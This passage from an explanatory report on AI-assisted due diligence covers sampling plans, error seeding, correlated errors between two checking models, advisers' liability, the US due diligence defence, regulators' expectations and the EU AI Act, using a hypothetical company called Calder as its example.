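The other 340 claims are minor, and the error budget allows about 1% of them to be wrong. Proving that would take a long time. To be 95% confident that no more than three are wrong, reviewers would have to check 179 and find no errors, which is another 15 hours. A random sample of 60 takes five hours and serves as an alarm instead. The chance that it goes off depends on how many errors the reviewers need to find before they stop:

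| Wrong claims among the 340 | Sample of 60 contains at least one | Sample of 60 contains at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (about 1%) | 44% | 8% |
| 17 (5%) | 97% | 84% |
| 34 (10%) | More than 99% | 99% |

Stopping at two errors is a reasonable rule. It lets through most reports that meet the budget and halts most of those with an error rate of 5%. Because the reviewers choose the claims at random, these odds hold even if the errors cluster.

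The table assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. To measure whether they do, a colleague can plant false claims in the review copy and count how many the reviewers find, a method that software engineers call error seeding. Suppose they find 16 of 20 planted errors in claims they have checked in full, or 80%. If they also find eight real errors, the draft probably contained

8 ÷ 0.80 = 10

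real errors, of which two remain. This is a rough estimate. With only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so as many as six real errors might remain. Planting five errors in each of 20 deals would give a better measure. If reviewers found 80 of those 100, the range would narrow to between 71% and 87%.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the measured rate will be too high. Calder's set should include a figure from the wrong year, a citation that doesn't support its claim, a number from the superseded accounts and a deleted finding. Regular planting may also keep reviewers alert, since they know there is something to find. A planted error could reach the client, so code should restore the original text and compare the two versions before anyone signs.

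The stop rule should be in writing before the review begins, while nobody is under pressure to close the deal. For Calder it could be:

- if a reviewer finds one false material claim, or two errors in the sample, the report doesn't go out;
- the team finds the cause and checks every claim that shares it, such as every figure from the same file;
- reviewers then draw a new random sample, because the team has already corrected the old one;
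- if the second sample also fails, accountants redo the affected chapters from the source documents.

The second step matters most. Correcting a single figure from the superseded accounts would leave all the others wrong.

### Does a second model help?

A second model is much cheaper than a second accountant. If two models each miss 10% of false claims and their misses are independent, both will miss 1% of them (10% × 10%). But the models may tend to miss the same claims, because they are trained on similar text and given the same documents.

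The correlation coefficient φ measures this overlap. It is zero if the misses are independent and one if both models always miss the same claims. If each misses a share q, both miss

q² + φq(1 − q)

With q = 10% and φ = 0.43, that is 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09, or about 4.9%. The next table applies this to the 20 false claims in Calder's draft. The last column assumes that the outcomes for different claims are independent.

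| Checkers | Share of errors missed | Errors left out of 20 | Chance of catching all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 2.0 | 12% |
| Two models, φ = 0.43 | 4.9% | 1.0 | 37% |
| Two models, φ = 0.21 | 2.9% | 0.6 | 56% |
| Two independent models | 1% | 0.2 | 82% |

Both values of φ come from Sánchez, who compared the errors that six models, each from a different company, made on the 41 data-room questions. The average correlation across the 15 pairs of models was 0.43. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were missed by four or more. A provisional rescoring that accepted more equivalent answers reduced the average correlation to 0.21 and the share missed by four or more to 14%. Some of the apparent overlap therefore probably came from the original marking, which had rejected the same valid answers from several models.

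These figures come from models answering questions, and the errors of models that check claims could overlap more or less. Sánchez draws no conclusion about how well a group of models would work together. But the direction was the same under both scoring methods, so a buyer shouldn't multiply two models' miss rates and advertise the result as their combined miss rate.

Some errors will get past both models. If both receive only the superseded accounts, both will approve EBITDA of £6.3 million, whichever companies built them. It is therefore more useful to vary the evidence the models see than to use models from different vendors. The second model could start from the question, search the data room itself and answer without seeing the draft. Code would then compare the two answers, and a person would look into any difference.

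Suppose an accountant misses 40% of errors, as people did on average in Panko's spreadsheet experiments, and a model misses 10%. If they work independently, together they will miss 4%. But if the accountant sees the model's verdict first and accepts every claim marked "supported", the pair will miss every error the model misses, or 10%. The accountant should therefore record a verdict before seeing the model's.

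Two checkers also raise more false alarms than one. At the rate estimated earlier for FinGround, each would flag six or seven of Calder's true claims. Even if they flagged entirely different claims, resolving those flags would take little more than an hour, which is worthwhile.

### Claims against advisers, sellers and vendors

When an error gets through, a buyer can't recover its loss from a language model. Sánchez points out that the consequences fall on the person who signs, not on the model.

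The buyer's main claim is against the firm it hired. Under English law, a firm has to perform a professional service with reasonable care and skill, unless the contract sets a higher standard. This duty doesn't guarantee that every figure is right. The buyer has to show that a competent accountant would have avoided the error, that it relied on the report and that the error caused its loss. A firm would struggle to defend a citation to a study that nobody had tried to open. It might have a good defence if a seller had forged both the customer list and the replies that seemed to confirm it.

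Even a strong claim may recover only part of the loss, because advisers usually cap their liability in the engagement letter. The misread bank loans could cost Calder's buyer £4.5 million, and with a cap of £2 million, the buyer would bear at least £2.5 million of that. English courts can reject an unreasonable cap, but they tend to uphold caps that businesses have negotiated with legal advice. Deloitte's letter to the Australian department included a notice that a statutory scheme limited the firm's liability.

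A bank that lends to the buyer may have no claim against the accountants who wrote the due diligence report. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to an investor that had relied on the audited accounts when taking over the company. Lenders therefore commonly ask the accountants for a reliance letter, which lets the lender rely on the report as if it had commissioned it.

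Claims against the seller depend on what the seller promised. Bloomberg Government gives the example of a seller whose performance turns out to be overstated because AI misjudged the numbers, which could lead to a misrepresentation claim. But if the seller's accounts were correct and the buyer's software misread them, the seller has not broken a promise.

Software vendors usually exclude liability for wrong output in their standard terms. A press release promising "zero hallucinations" protects a buyer much less than a contractual warranty that defines hallucination and requires the vendor to pay if the tool falls short.

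The consulting cases suggest terms for an engagement letter. The Australian department got money back partly because the contract tied the last payment to quality. In Canada, Deloitte said it was "fully responsible for the quality of our work", according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, but by late November 2025 nobody had announced a refund. Calder's buyer should require the firm to disclose every use of AI, keep the logs, correct errors at its own cost and repay part of the fee if it skips the agreed review.

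### The due diligence defence in US law

In the United States, "due diligence" is also a legal defence. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over false or misleading statements in the registration statement for a public offering. The issuing company has almost no defence, but its directors and the underwriting banks can escape liability if, after a reasonable investigation, they had reasonable grounds to believe the statements were true. For parts that rely on a named expert, such as audited accounts, they need only show that they had no reasonable grounds for doubt.

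In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), the court held that an underwriter's investigation must include a reasonable attempt to verify what the company says. BarChris's prospectus contained false figures, and the underwriters had questioned managers but largely accepted their answers. Software that only summarises the company's own files would not meet that standard, however faithful the summary. In the WorldCom litigation (2004), another court added that underwriters can't rely even on audited accounts if they have seen warning signs.

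AI could strengthen the defence, since a bank that read every contract has investigated more than a bank that read only a sample. The AI's logs could also weaken the defence. If the software flagged an odd pattern in Calder's December sales and nobody followed it up, the log would help investors prove that the bank had been warned.

A vendor's program can't replace the named expert, because the law reserves that role for accountants, engineers, appraisers and other professionals who have consented to being named.

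None of this applies directly to a private purchase of Calder, because Section 11 covers registered offerings. In *Gustafson v. Alloyd* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a related provision, on false statements in a prospectus, didn't cover a private contract to sell a company. The defence would become relevant if the buyer later listed Calder's shares in New York.

### What regulators expect

US and British regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones for diligence.

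FINRA, which supervises US brokers, told firms in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggests that firms log prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and have people regularly check the output for errors. Brokers who recommend private share offerings also have a long-standing duty to investigate the issuer, which they can't fulfill just by buying a tool.

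The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates many of the fund managers who buy companies like Calder. In its 2019 guidance on their duties, it expects advisers to investigate an investment well enough to avoid basing their advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. The SEC proposed rules on predictive technology in 2023 but withdrew them in 2025. It has also pursued firms that exaggerate their use of AI (AI-washing), and Bloomberg Government reports that this enforcement has increased. Fund managers who tell investors that their diligence is free of hallucinations should therefore have evidence for that claim.

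In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including those that make named senior managers accountable. Much of accountants' diligence work falls outside its remit, but their professional code requires competence and due care. The Financial Reporting Council, which oversees auditors, reported in 2025 that the six largest audit firms weren't formally measuring how automated tools affected the quality of their audits. A buyer could ask these firms whether they also measure the tools' effect on diligence.

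The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) requires lawyers to verify AI output independently, to a degree that suits the tool and the task. By that test, a list of file names needs much less checking than a statement that no other customer can leave after the sale.

A breach may not lead to professional discipline, as the Newfoundland case shows. A buyer gets better protection from the terms of its own contract.

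### Is a diligence tool high-risk under the EU AI Act?

AI tools used for most diligence work are not "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, though some papers on financial AI assume they are. High-risk status would bring duties on documentation, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act classifies systems by what people use them for, and its short list of high-risk uses in finance covers judging the creditworthiness of individuals, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Reading a company's accounts and contracts is not on the list.

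Some parts of a deal could still fall under the Act. If Calder's founder were guaranteeing a loan and the lender used software to score the founder's personal credit, that would probably be a high-risk use. Software that ranked Calder's employees to decide whom to keep after the sale might also qualify, because the Act's high-risk list covers decisions about promotion and dismissal.

The original Act applied the high-risk duties to listed uses from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The earlier date still appears in papers and sales material. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those inside most diligence tools, took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. These rules apply mainly to the model's developer and don't require anyone to check whether the report on Calder is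 correct.
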